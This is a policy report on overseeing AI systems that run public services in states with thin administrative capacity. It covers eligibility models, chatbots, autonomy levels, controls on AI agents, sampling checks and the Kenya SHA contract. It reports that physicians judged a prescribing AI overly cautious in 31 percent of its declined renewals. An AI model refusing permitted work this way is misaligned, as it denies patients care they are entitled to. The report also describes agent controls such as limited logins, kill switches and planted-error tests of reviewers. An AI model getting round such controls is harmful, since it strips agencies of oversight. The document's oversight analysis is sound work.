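# Overseeing AI systems that deliver public services where the state has little capacity to check them

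## What these systems do and what thin state capacity means for checking them

Governments in low- and middle-income countries now use artificial intelligence to run parts of their public services. A ministry may use a statistical model to choose which households receive cash, a chatbot to answer farmers' questions, or software that reads a nurse's notes and suggests a correction. A public body (the agency) offers the service in its own name, and a company or non-profit (the vendor) often builds or runs the software.

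Overseeing such a system means noticing when it gets a case wrong, correcting the decision and holding someone accountable for the mistake. This takes administrative capacity, meaning the staff, records, budget and authority a state has for carrying out, checking and correcting decisions. Many of the states with the strongest reasons to use AI have little of this capacity.

### Five kinds of system

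The systems differ in what they put out, and so in who is likely to notice a mistake.

| Kind | What it puts out | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility model | A score that settles who gets a benefit or how much a household pays, as with Kenya's health-insurance premiums | An entitled family gets nothing, or a bill it cannot afford. A family with no claim gets money and keeps quiet |
| Record matching | A finding that entries in different databases do or do not belong to the same person | Someone drops off a list, or a stranger's land or pension appears under their name |
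| Advice chatbot | An answer in words, often in a local language | Often nowhere: a farmer follows bad advice and blames the rain |
| Clinical decision support | Comments on a health worker's notes, with the decision left to the worker | The worker accepts a wrong suggestion, or misses a diagnosis that the software also missed |
| AI agent | An action, such as filing an application or ordering a payment | Money moves before anyone has looked, or a task quietly fails to finish |

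Exclusion error is the share of people entitled to a benefit whom an eligibility model leaves out, and an inclusion error is a benefit given to someone who is not entitled to it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes a cash programme in Bangladesh for the poorest 21 percent of households, where researchers compared two ways of finding them. They tested a proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from things that are easy to see, such as roof material or a radio, and a machine-learning model that used more than 1,500 features of people's phone records. The proxy means test found 52 percent of the poor households and the phone model found 32 percent, compared with the 21 percent that random selection would have found.

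Take 1,000 households with the same mix. There are 210 poor households and 210 places. The phone model gives 67 of the places to poor households and misses the other 143, an exclusion error of 68 percent. Those 143 places go to households that are not poor. They make up 68 percent of all recipients, but only 18 percent of the 790 households that are not poor, and either figure can pass for "the inclusion error", so anyone who quotes one should state the denominator. (The two 68s match because the programme has exactly as many places as there are poor households. Each one the model misses frees a place for somebody else.)

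### What is in use in late 2026

Nobody has a census of these systems. The closest substitute is the World Bank's count of government purchases, for which its staff used a language model to sort 6.1 million procurement contracts. Of the AI systems in those records, 88.7 percent serve internal functions of government, and 78.5 percent are older predictive or optimisation models, which forecast, classify or rank. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, accounts for 7.6 percent. The share serving internal functions is similar in low- and lower-middle-income countries, at about 90 percent of 1,825 contracts. The count excludes free tools and anything an agency builds itself, so it probably understates how common chatbots are.

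Record matching has no separate category in that count because it is usually part of an ID or benefits database. India's farmer registry, for example, had issued 76.3 million farmer IDs by November 2025, each linked to land records, livestock, crops and benefits, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026).

Chatbots and forecasts also reach millions of people. Kisan e-Mitra, the Indian government's voice chatbot for questions about farm schemes, had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025, and the government has since proposed a broader farming assistant, Bharat-VISTAAR. In 2025 India also texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers. FarmerChat, from the organisation Digital Green, has handled over 16 million queries from 1.3 million users in six countries, according to the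 Center for Global Development's *Why AI Is Eating the Policy World*. These figures all measure traffic, not how many answers were right.

Clinical decision support built on language models is at an earlier stage. The World Bank called the evidence from poorer countries mixed as of early 2026 and does not yet treat such tools as a priority. One finding from Nigeria is that the health workers who served as the check on the software judged its feedback helpful but were not good at telling good advice from bad.

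Most deployed systems still advise or classify, and few act alone. ITWeb, a technology news site, reports that full-scale use of autonomous agents in South African government remains some years away. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) treats them as a prospect for which Latin American governments need stronger institutions. Richer governments are not far ahead. America.gov, the US federal chatbot that opened in September 2026, only gives information, though *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that applications and renewals would be added from 2027.

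Citizens can use their own AI agents to deal with government, but so far they mostly use AI to write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 surges in demand that officials or credible outsiders attributed to AI. In almost all of them, people had a chatbot draft the text and did the rest by hand. In March 2026, *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) tested whether agents could even reach the official page for a birth certificate. In all 166 countries, the models scored higher at describing services than at reaching them. Those models are already old, and Vota (2026), in *Please Build Social Services for AI Agents That Finish the Job*, expects most people to deal with their government through an agent within a few years.

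Exceptions include Singapore's tax chatbot, which lets people change a payment plan and pay, and Diia.AI, a platform Ukraine has started for agent-run services. Others are plain automation, but an eligibility model that triggers payments directly still acts alone, whatever its vendor calls it. South Africa's tax authority completed 5.8 million automatic assessments in 2025 and paid out more than $580 million in refunds within 72 hours. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's Novissi programme used a model to score every mobile subscriber in the country and sent money to the phones of those ranked poorest.

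### Administrative capacity in four numbers

Four things about a state matter most for checking an AI system, and an official can put a rough number on each.

The first limit on checking is the number of staff per case. India has about one agricultural extension worker, an official who advises farmers in person, for every 5,000 farmers. The national guideline is one per 400 farmers in hilly areas and one per 750 to 1,100 elsewhere. At ten farms a day and 220 working days a year, a worker would need about two years and three months to visit each farmer once. Any safeguard that relies on staff to check a system's output has to be workable at staffing levels like these.

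An agency can also measure the quality of its records by the share of entries that prove true when someone goes and checks. In many governments, the rules and case histories are held in PDF manuals, old computer systems and the memories of long-serving staff, and registries are incomplete or out of date. A model that learns from such records will have the same gaps, and an auditor who uses them to test the model will miss the same people.

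An audit office's reach is the share of AI systems in use that it can examine in a year. Even well-funded states do little such checking. Of 36 countries in the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 11 audit AI systems after deployment and eight have a channel for citizens' feedback or complaints. There seems to be no comparable count for low-income countries, but they probably do no better.

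The last issue is what it costs a citizen to complain. Aneja, Gupta and John, in *Exploring the Potential of AI to Usher in a New Governance Paradigm*, note that complicated rules and poor information force people in Asia and the Pacific to make several trips to government offices. Schmitz and colleagues model people as approaching a government service when the expected benefit exceeds the cost, and the same model applies to complaints. Suppose a complaint takes two trips at $3 each in fares and lost wages, and one complaint in four succeeds. Complaining is then worthwhile only if the benefit at stake is worth more than $6 ÷ 0.25 = $24. If a monthly food ration is worth $10, a sensible person who expects to win back only one month's ration won't complain.

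### Digital ID and mobile money

A digital ID is a number that identifies one person in a government's computers, together with a way for that person to prove the number is theirs. In India's Aadhaar system, an official records a person's fingerprints and irises at enrolment. Later, at a ration shop for instance, a scanner takes a new reading and the central system returns a yes or a no. The number also makes it far easier for an agency to match its own list with land, tax or pension records. But a worn fingerprint or a dead connection can produce a "no" for the right person. In Aadhaar's early years, such failures delayed or denied benefits, particularly in vulnerable and remote communities. Liang, Sheng and colleagues call this effect "automation of exclusion" in *AI for the Next Generation of Public Services*.

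Mobile money is an account tied to a phone number. Holders deposit and withdraw cash through local shopkeepers instead of a bank branch, and they can send or receive transfers with a basic phone. Kenya's M-PESA carries government payments to places without a bank, and Togo could start Novissi quickly only because mobile money was already widespread there. Mobile money is useful to an overseer because every payment leaves a record of the date, amount and phone number. However, the record identifies only the SIM card and does not prove who was holding it. Some poor households have no SIM, and others change numbers often. In the Bangladesh study, the researchers could not link 6 percent of households to any phone records.

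### Why a silent error lasts, and why governments use AI anyway

People who receive money by mistake have no reason to report it. Those the system wrongly leaves out have reason to complain, but they may not know they were entitled, and they aren't on any list an official is likely to read. How many of them the agency learns about depends on how many complain and how many complaints it follows up.

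A rough calculation shows how much the time it takes an agency to find a fault depends on complaints and follow-up. Suppose a model wrongly excludes N people, a share c of them complain each month, and the agency investigates a share r of those complaints. The agency then investigates N × c × r valid complaints a month, and the average wait for the first is about 1 ÷ (N × c × r) months. As an invented example, suppose the model wrongly excludes 200 people. If 5 percent of them complain each month and the agency investigates half the complaints, it investigates five a month and reaches the first in about a week on average. If only 0.5 percent complain each month and the agency investigates 5 percent of the complaints, the average wait is 20 months.

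Even states with strong institutions can be slow to discover an automated system's mistakes. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated system at the Dutch tax administration wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, disproportionately people from migrant backgrounds. The cabinet did not resign over it until 2021. The World Bank expects mistakes to last longer where institutions are weaker and people have fewer ways to contest a decision. The reasoning is sound, though nobody appears to have measured the delay across countries.

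The same shortage of people and records is the main argument for using AI. The World Bank says in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that the technology is especially valuable where trained professionals, reliable records and public capacity are limited. Fewer than 1,000 radiologists serve all low-income countries combined. In clinics in Bangladesh, AI-based screening for a diabetic eye disease raised the number of patients screened per day by 39.5 percent, and in Sierra Leone a machine-learning tool for managing supplies increased access to essential medicines by 19 percent. Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* (2026), the record of a policy dialogue at a British conference centre, describes the risk of not adopting AI in overstretched systems as comparable to the risk of deploying it.

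How those risks compare in a given programme depends on what the AI replaces. The proxy means test in Bangladesh missed 48 percent of poor households, so a new model that missed 40 percent would be an improvement. A chatbot that gives some wrong answers may still be more useful than an extension worker who never comes. The phone model was cheaper to run than the proxy means test but missed 68 percent of poor households. A ministry could only learn how much accuracy it was giving up by visiting households, and it lacks the staff to do so.

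### Three jobs, and who can do them

Many people can share the work of *seeing an error*. The person affected may know first. A front-line worker may notice that several families in one village have lost the same benefit. The agency can run field checks, which are visits or phone calls to compare the system's record with the facts, and the vendor has the logs. Journalists and charities can collect cases from outside. The supreme audit institution, a country's highest public auditor, can usually demand files that they cannot get.

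*Correcting it* requires authority to change the record, which far fewer people have. A district clerk may see that an entry is wrong but be unable to change it. The vendor may be able to repair the model, but only the agency can restore a family's benefit, either on its own initiative or by court order. Recourse is any route by which a person can have a decision explained, reviewed and reversed. Reversing one decision doesn't fix the fault that caused it, so somebody also has to look for everyone else the fault affected.

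*Making someone answer for it* requires knowing who is responsible. Wilton Park's participants concluded that an AI-supported decision needs a clearly accountable human owner. Without one, a ministry can blame the vendor while the vendor blames the ministry's data. Parliaments, courts and auditors can demand an answer, and a funder can hold back the next payment. In the Dutch case, parliament held an inquiry and the government fell, but by then people had lost jobs, gone bankrupt and divorced because of the false accusations.

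### Two sampling rules

An agency with too few staff to check every case can check a random sample and use two short formulas to work out how much it can infer from the results.

If a check of n randomly chosen cases finds no faults, we can be 95 percent confident that the true fault rate is below about 3/n (the "rule of three"). This is because a fault rate of p would produce n clean cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Suppose an officer phones 100 people chosen at random from the 200,000 whom a system has removed from a benefit, and finds that every removal was correct. The rate of wrongful removal could still be as high as 3 percent, or 6,000 people.

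The other formula gives the sample needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin e, again with 95 percent confidence:

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / e²

The 3.84 is 1.96 squared, from the normal distribution. If an official expects about 20 percent of the entries in a register to be wrong and wants the true figure to within 5 percentage points, they need to check 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² = 246 entries. An official who has no idea of the rate can safely use p = 0.5, which gives 384. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of checks. The size of the population hardly matters, so 384 checks are enough for a large district or a whole country, but a separate figure for each of ten districts takes ten samples of that size.

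Both rules assume that the sample is random and that the checker reaches everyone in it. They don't apply to a hundred satisfied callers to a helpline, who aren't a random sample, and a phone survey leaves out people without phones. Exclusion error is harder to measure because its denominator is everyone entitled to the benefit, and the agency has no list of them. Measuring the phone model's 68 percent to within 5 points requires a sample of 335 poor households. Where 21 percent of households are poor, a team would have to visit about 1,600 households to find that many.

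### Which cases get written down

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from places where someone was able to study them. Aneja and colleagues found few documented cases in Asia and the Pacific with evidence over time, and most of those came from high-income countries such as Singapore and South Korea or from well-resourced provincial administrations in China. Schmitz and colleagues deliberately searched countries where governments commonly report on administrative matters. Of the roughly 15,800 contracts behind the World Bank's procurement shares, 80 percent come from high-income countries and 374 from low-income ones. In health, a review that screened more than 280,000 papers found only 17 studies that measured the causal effect of front-line AI tools on patients, quality of care or costs in low-resource settings.

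Kenya and India supply many of the best-documented failures because they have courts that hear claims against the government and newspapers that report them. Togo's programme is well known because researchers helped to build it and published the results. The weakest states often have neither these institutions nor this kind of research. Faults there probably take at least as long to discover as they did in Kenya and India, and remedies that relied on a Kenyan court or an Indian newspaper may not be available.

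## Deciding what the system may do without a person

Before launch, an agency chooses how far an AI system can take a case before a person has to act. This choice largely determines how many staff the agency will need for oversight. There are four levels, shown here for a pension claim.

| Level | What the system does | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Explains the rules or brings up the claimant's record | An official works out the answer and acts on it |
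| Recommend | Proposes granting or refusing this claim | An official accepts or overrules the proposal before it takes effect |
| Decide | Enters the grant or refusal in the register | Staff pay according to the register, and look at the decision only after a complaint or a spot check |
| Carry out | Enters the decision and orders the payment | Nobody has to do anything before the money moves |

An agency can set a different level of autonomy for each kind of decision. For example, it may let software grant pensions by itself but have an official decide whenever the software recommends a refusal. If officials have only a few seconds for each recommendation and accept them all, a system that was meant only to recommend is making the decisions, even though nobody chose to let it.

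### Four tests for choosing a level

The agency should first ask whether it can undo the system's action. It can withdraw a trading licence issued by mistake, but it can rarely recover cash taken out of a mobile-money account. If it wrongly withholds a family's benefits, it can pay them later, but it can't undo the months the family went short of food. The US state of Utah, which is running trials of AI prescribing, uses a version of this test. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office is more reluctant to test uses in which a mistake could do serious or lasting harm.

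Delay also does harm. Making people wait a week for food aid after a flood may be worse than making some wrong payments, though the same wait for a parking permit is only a nuisance.

The agency should also ask who would notice an error. Applicants will usually know if the system refuses them, but people whom a model scored without an application, as in Togo's Novissi programme, may never learn that they missed out.

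Some results are easier to check against facts than others. A clerk can check a claimant's age against a birth record in a minute, but checking a poverty score takes a household survey.

| Act | Can the agency undo it? | Cost of delay | Who would notice an error? | Fact to check against | Highest sensible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a trading licence | Yes | A shop may have to close | The trader or an inspector | Fee paid, inspection passed | Carry out |
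| Add a family to a food list | It can stop later rations | High | Nobody, if the family isn't entitled | Income is hard to verify | Carry out, with a cap |
| Cancel a ration card | Only in part | A few undeserved rations | The family, at the shop | A death or a move, but hardly income | Recommend |

Participants at a roundtable held by the think tank ORF Middle East also wanted governments to start with licence renewals, parking and permits. They would keep human decision-making central in health, immigration and welfare. That seems too broad for welfare, because it treats granting food and taking it away as equally risky.

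The tests can be combined in one rough inequality. Reviewing a case before the system acts is worthwhile if

p × q × h > c + d

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and h is the harm from an error that gets through. On the other side, c is the cost of the reviewer's time and d is the cost of making the person wait.

Suppose each review in a cash programme costs $0.25 in staff time and $0.50 in delay, and reviewers catch half of all errors. If 5 percent of approvals are wrong and each wastes $10, reviewing an approval saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 = $0.25 and costs $0.75. If 20 percent of refusals are wrong and each costs a family $60, reviewing a refusal saves $6. But if reviewers catch only one error in 20, reviewing a refusal saves $0.60, which is less than the $0.75 it costs.

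### Why "a human reviews every decision" fails

An official who spends five minutes on each case can review 96 cases in eight hours. Checking every decision of a system that makes 10,000 a day would therefore take about 104 officials. If each official reviews for five hours a day, which is more realistic, it would take 167.

Few agencies with little administrative capacity can spare 104 officials. If an agency has seven, each with 480 minutes, and still promises to review all 10,000 cases, each case gets 7 × 480 ÷ 10,000 = 0.34 minutes, or about 20 seconds, which is long enough to click "approve" but too short to review the case.

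Suppose 6 percent of the decisions are adverse, meaning they refuse, reduce or end a benefit, or raise what a person must pay. If officials review only those 600 decisions, seven of them can give each one the full five minutes (600 ÷ 96 = 6.25).

Seven officials can handle 672 cases a day, only 72 more than the usual 600. If a faulty data file pushes the adverse share from 6 to 20 percent, 2,000 cases arrive each day and the backlog grows by 1,328 a day. Managers will then be tempted to let refusals through unread, just when something has probably gone wrong. The agency should decide beforehand that no adverse decision takes effect without review, and that a sudden rise in the queue stops the system.

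In five minutes, an official also only has time to reread the file. If the register lists a car that the family sold years ago, the official sees the same wrong entry that the software used. Calling the family might take 20 minutes, which would raise the number of officials needed from seven to 25. If each official made ten home visits a day, the 600 cases would need 60 officials.

### Automatic approval, human refusal

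Given this arithmetic, the system may approve a case by itself, but only a person may refuse one. This reserves scarce staff for the decisions that can leave an entitled family with nothing.

A prescription service in Utah divides its work in a similar way. Doctronic's software considers requests to renew existing prescriptions. It recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. If 28 percent of the agency's 10,000 daily decisions needed a person, it would need 30 reviewers instead of seven, so it should measure its own share before it promises that a person will make every refusal.

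The rule is simple to apply to people already receiving a benefit, because their payments continue until an official has reviewed their case. But new applicants get nothing while they wait, so an indefinite wait has the same effect as a refusal. The agency therefore needs a deadline after which it pays them provisionally.

One objection to automatic approval is that it invites fraud. People will learn which answers lead to a payment, and a chatbot can help thousands of them write those answers.

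A cap on what the system can pay each person before a further check limits losses from fraud. Suppose 3 percent of a day's 9,400 approvals, or 282, are fraudulent. With a $20 cap, the agency loses at most $5,640 before that check. If the system paid three months' benefit of $60 at once, the agency would lose $16,920.

Officials have to rely on later checks for the rest, but random checks are a weak deterrent. If officials later check a share s of approvals and the penalty is f, someone who cheats for $20 loses money on average when s × f > (1 − s) × $20. With one approval in ten checked, the penalty must exceed $180, which an agency will struggle to collect from a poor household. The agency still needs random checks to measure fraud, and 300 clean cases would indicate a rate below 1 percent. To catch organised fraud, staff would do better to look for clusters, such as dozens of approved payments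 going to one phone account.

The rule works badly where a programme has a fixed number of places. If a programme pays the 10,000 households that a model ranks as poorest, each wrong approval takes a place from another household, so automating either approvals or refusals can do harm. In such programmes, an agency could have officials review the households just below the cut-off and keep some places free for successful appeals.

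### Do reviewers correct the machine or merely approve?

Human refusal protects people only if the reviewers sometimes overrule the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in Doctronic's first five months there, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the software recommended. In the remaining cases they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the file. The second physician usually thought the extra information unnecessary, and in 97 percent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians called the software overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases it had declined to renew on clinical grounds.

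These reviewers clearly weren't approving everything. But they were Doctronic's own physicians, the sample was small, and the figures measure agreement rather than correctness. The state has begun an independent review.

High agreement can come from a good system or from inattentive reviewers. If the software is right in a share a of cases and reviewers catch a share q of its errors, without raising false alarms, then

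agreement = a + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Reviewers will agree with software 95 percent of the time if it is right 95 percent of the time and they catch every error. They will also agree with it 95 percent of the time if it is right only 80 percent of the time and they catch a quarter of its errors (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95). An agency that loosens its oversight once agreement passes a threshold will therefore loosen it sooner if its reviewers stop paying attention.

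Planting errors is a better test. A supervisor adds recommendations known to be wrong to the queue, counts how many the reviewers catch, and removes the rest before they take effect. If the reviewers catch all of 60 planted errors, the supervisor can be about 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that their miss rate is below 5 percent. The test takes only five hours of reviewing.

A welfare clerk in an understaffed district will probably do worse than Doctronic's physicians, who had medical training and a regulator watching. The Nigerian health workers mentioned earlier liked the software's feedback but were not good at telling sound advice from bad. A clerk may also have to write a justification for overruling the system but not for agreeing with it, a rule the agency can change at no cost.

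### Controls on an AI agent

An agent takes several actions in a row, so an official who looks only at the final result may catch a mistake too late. The IDB gives the example of an agent that renews business licences. It would fetch the registry entry, read the inspection records, look for inconsistencies and pass only the difficult cases to a person.

Such an agent needs its own login with a short list of permitted acts. It might be allowed to read inspection records but not edit them, and to renew a licence but not cancel one. The registry and the payment system have to enforce these limits themselves, because the agent can misread or ignore a written instruction. The IDB describes a proposed design, Governance-as-a-Service, in which separate software checks each action before it goes ahead. In experiments, it blocked high-risk actions without disrupting the agent's useful work. Separate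 logins also make it harder for one agent to impersonate another, a danger that participants in ORF Middle East's roundtable raised.

Spending limits should cover each payment, each recipient and each day. The daily limit determines how much the agency can lose before anyone notices a fault. If an agent can pay out $10,000 a day and the office takes three days to notice a fault, the agency can lose $30,000. An official can set the daily limit by dividing the loss the agency could survive by the number of days it usually takes to notice a fault.

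Just before the agent files or pays anything, the citizen sees or hears what it is about to send, in their own language, and confirms it with a PIN. This catches a misspelt name or an old account number. It doesn't help if the agent has applied the wrong rule, since the citizen is unlikely to know the right one, and it offers little protection to someone whose relative holds the phone. People who must confirm every step will also stop reading, so an agency should ask only when the person would lose something or the act is hard to reverse.

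The action log records the time of each act, the person it concerned, the data the agent used, the software version, and the entry before and after the change. ORF Middle East's participants wanted such logs for every AI-enabled decision and a named official responsible for each highly autonomous system. No official can read thousands of entries a day, so a workable routine is to read a random sample, plus every case in which the agent reached one of its limits.

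To undo an act, an official needs that earlier entry and enough time to use it. If the payment system holds each transfer for 24 hours, an official can cancel it during that time. Once the recipient has withdrawn the cash, the agency has to recover it as a debt. The roundtable also recommended a "kill switch" that halts the agent at once. Someone then has to deal with the cases left half-finished, such as a trader whose old licence the agent has closed without issuing the new one.

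### What government agents do today

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh offers government services over WhatsApp through a platform called Mana Mitra. By July 2026 it covered 1,126 services in 35 departments and had recorded 34.2 million sessions with 5.82 million citizens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AP's Mana Mitra Whatsapp Governance Platform Expands to Offer 1,126 Govt Services* (2026). The platform also handles money, and 21 temples took 129.1 million rupees through it in one month, according to Viswanath's *21 temples in Andhra Pradesh earn Rs 12.91 crore* (2026).

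Bookings and payments like these follow fixed rules and don't need an AI's judgment. People with disabilities can use Mana Mitra to book an assessment slot and download their certificate, according to Andhrajyothy's *దివ్యాంగులకు గుడ్ న్యూస్* (2026), but booking a slot is much less consequential than deciding who counts as disabled. Residents also used it to send complaints during a cyclone in October, and Andhrajyothy's *తుఫాన్‌ వేళ.. ‘మనమిత్ర’ భరోసా!* (2026) reported that 95 percent had been resolved. Calling 100 randomly chosen complainants would test whether they agree that their complaints were resolved.

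Ukraine's Diia.AI is closer to a true agent, but its first complete service when it opened in September 2025 was modest. Citizens could request an income certificate in the chat. The certificate restates figures the state already holds, so an error is easy to check and correct. Estonia's Bürokratt, which links AI assistants in more than 18 government organisations, mostly informs people about which service they need and the steps involved.

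The United Arab Emirates has announced a much larger goal of moving 50 percent of government sectors and services to agents within two years, according to ORF Middle East. The country has widespread digital ID and mature online services, though the roundtable's participants warned that many of its services still don't connect with one another.

The plan's risk depends on what the government counts. Half of Mana Mitra's services would be 563, and an agency could reach that number by choosing only bookings and certificates, without delegating any difficult decisions. The number of adverse decisions that agents make without a person would be a more informative target to publish.

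In *The Agentic State*, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) make the optimistic case that agents will decide most back-office cases and escalate only unusual ones to a person, though they acknowledge that even the most digitally advanced administrations were only beginning to experiment. This design is weak in a state with poor records, because a wrong entry often looks ordinary. If a family's file wrongly shows a salary, for example, the error alone would not trigger escalation.

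### Staged release: Utah's prescribing pilot

An agency can start with full human review and loosen it as evidence builds up. Utah is doing this with a Nolla Health app that issues initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The app can choose only from a preapproved list of creams and gels. It treats adults and excludes severe acne, and the pilot ends on October 5, 2027 (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

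For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before it is issued. For patients 101 to 500, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review only a sample, plus any case involving a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the sample as weekly, while the state and ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) put it at 10 percent of prescriptions each month. Moving to the next stage requires 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

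Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must meet stricter thresholds. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires over 98 percent agreement on its first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and over 99 percent on the next 1,000, which physicians review afterwards. By the rule of three, a stage with no disagreements could establish at most, with 95 percent confidence, that the true disagreement rate is below about 1.2 percent for the first stage and 0.3 percent for the second.

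| Stage | Cases checked | With no faults found, the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first 100 patients | 100 | 3% |
| Nolla, up to the 500th patient | 500 in all | 0.6% |
| Nolla, one week's sample of 25 (invented volume) | 25 | 12% |
| Nolla, four such weeks together | 100 | 3% |
| Legion, first 250 requests | 250 | 1.2% |
| Legion, next 1,000 requests | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The weekly sample is too small to establish much by itself. Overseers can use it to catch a sudden deterioration, but for a reliable rate they have to pool several weeks in which the software didn't change.

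Rare harms can go unnoticed even in the early stages. If the app seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no case among the first 100 patients, and about a 61 percent chance among the first 500. During the first stage, physicians also stop bad prescriptions before they reach patients, so the number of prescriptions they correct is better evidence about the software than the number of injuries.

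A clean sample is also evidence only about the mix of cases in it. Doctronic's pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total across a list of 191 drugs, an average of fewer than two per drug. Utah has since changed the agreement so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. A welfare ministry could apply the same principle to districts or languages, so that good results in the capital aren't used to justify automatic decisions in a remote province.

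Doctors opposed Utah's arrangement. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter urging the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that the state declined because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The board and the state have since set up a working group. A state without an independent medical board would have needed another source for this criticism.

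A state with far fewer doctors could staff the opening stages. If each review takes five minutes, the first 100 patients take two physicians about 17 hours combined, and the next 400 take about 33 hours. Together, the two stages require little more than six working days from one doctor, spread over several months.

The 10 percent sample is harder to copy because the number of reviews grows with the service. At 100,000 prescriptions a month, doctors would have to review 10,000, which would take about 830 hours. Reviewing a fixed random sample of 300 takes 25 hours at any volume, and if the doctors find no faults in it, the fault rate is probably below 1 percent.

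Escalations would take far more time. If 28 percent of requests went to a doctor, as with Doctronic, 100,000 requests a month would produce 28,000 cases and more than 2,300 hours of work. Nolla's patients can also consult a doctor for free at any hour. Where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away, a nurse with a written protocol and a phone line to a district hospital might have to take most of these cases.

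After a serious adverse event, Utah requires a report within 24 hours and a return to full physician review. At 100,000 prescriptions a month, full review would occupy more than 50 doctors. A state that couldn't spare that many doctors would have to keep the service smaller or keep the clinics' old procedure ready for when it switches the software off.

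## Contracts that let the agency inspect, change and stop the system

An official can read an agent's log, plant errors in a review queue or switch the software off only if the vendor has made that possible. An agency with few staff gets this access mainly through its contract. Someone negotiates the terms once, and the vendor then does the repetitive work of exporting records, rerunning tests and reporting faults. In Utah's prescribing pilots, for example, companies must meet agreed thresholds before moving to the next stage.

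A contract can also be easy to enforce. Suppose a vendor bills $50,000 a month and the agency may keep 10 percent whenever the logs arrive late. A finance officer who checks one date a month can then impose a $5,000 penalty without an inspector or a court.

### Who holds what

Four parties usually stand behind a public AI service, and each can change or end it in a different way.

| Party | What it holds | What it can do alone |
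|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The underlying model and the timetable for new versions | Change or retire a version, or close an account |
| Local vendor | The application, the logs and often the only staff who understand them | Alter the instructions, thresholds or software |
| Funder | The budget and the grant conditions | Stop paying |
| Ministry | The legal authority, the registers and the duty to citizens | Stop using the output, if it has another way to work |

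The ministry normally has a contract only with the vendor, so it can't demand anything from the developer that the vendor hasn't secured. The contract should require the vendor to get matching terms from its suppliers. Otherwise the vendor may promise the ministry 30 days' notice of a new model even though the developer hasn't agreed to give the vendor any notice.

### Kenya's health information system

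Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA), which runs the national health insurance, began operating in October 2024. It relies on a digital platform that a private consortium supplies under a contract worth 104.8 billion shillings, or about $800 million. The platform consists largely of registries, patient files and claims software, though SHA also uses an eligibility model to set premiums. The contract's terms would cause the same trouble with any AI system.

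Auditor-General Nancy Gathungu reviewed the deal in an audit that became public in March 2025. Ndungu (2025) reports in *State sinks Ksh.104.8B into SHA system it neither owns nor controls* that the consortium keeps the system, its components and all the intellectual property. According to The Star (2025), only the infrastructure passes to the state. So when the contract ends, the ministry could own the hardware but have no right to run the software on it.

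Another clause bars the government from using the platform to create anything "which competes with the system". The quoted words forbid access only for this purpose, although The Standard took them to mean that the government can't access or control the system at all. The quoted words also cover anything with "similar functionalities", so a consortium's lawyers could argue that they rule out even a simple backup claims register.

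The payment terms weaken the state's position further. Under the contract, the consortium was to collect 2.5 percent of members' contributions, 5 percent of hospitals' claims and 1.5 percent for tracking medicines, which was projected to bring in 111 billion shillings over ten years. This money is paid at least once a week into an escrow account held by a third party. The contract doesn't name the account's signatories. If the ministry isn't one of them, it can't easily withhold a payment when the consortium fails to deliver. Disputes go to arbitration under London rules, although Gathungu says that under Kenyan law they should go to a domestic review board.

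The government disputes critics' description of the deal. President William Ruto said the state had not bought the technology but had engaged "investors who own the equipment", Tongola reports in *Ruto denies Sh104bn SHA technology contract*. The head of the Digital Health Authority, Anthony Lenaiyara, said the money also pays for data centres, national registries and a system for tracing medicines. By this account, SHA uses only two of the platform's 43 systems and pays 25 shillings a year per person covered, Kamau (2026) reports in *SHA Recovers Millions as Health Facilities Admit to Fraudulent Claims*.

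The auditor's objection was about control. Leasing can be sensible for a government that is short of cash, and 25 shillings is about 20 US cents, but neither point answers the objection, because a government can be unable to leave even a cheap lease.

Gathungu did not recommend ending the contract. When members of parliament asked why, she told them the decision was theirs, Mwananchi reports. An auditor who exposes a bad clause can't renegotiate it, so objections need to be raised before the contract is signed. Kenya had little chance to object beforehand, because the ministry chose the supplier without competitive bidding and left the project out of its procurement plan.

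### What the High Court decided about the fee

Hospitals ended up paying a fee of 2 percent of each claim, capped at 5,000 shillings, instead of the planned 5 percent. In November 2026, Justice Reuben Nyakundi declared the fee unconstitutional because the government had introduced it without adequate public participation, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. Parliament's scrutiny of the regulations did not make up for this, according to Gitonga in *Court declares controversial SHA 2pc health levy unconstitutional*.

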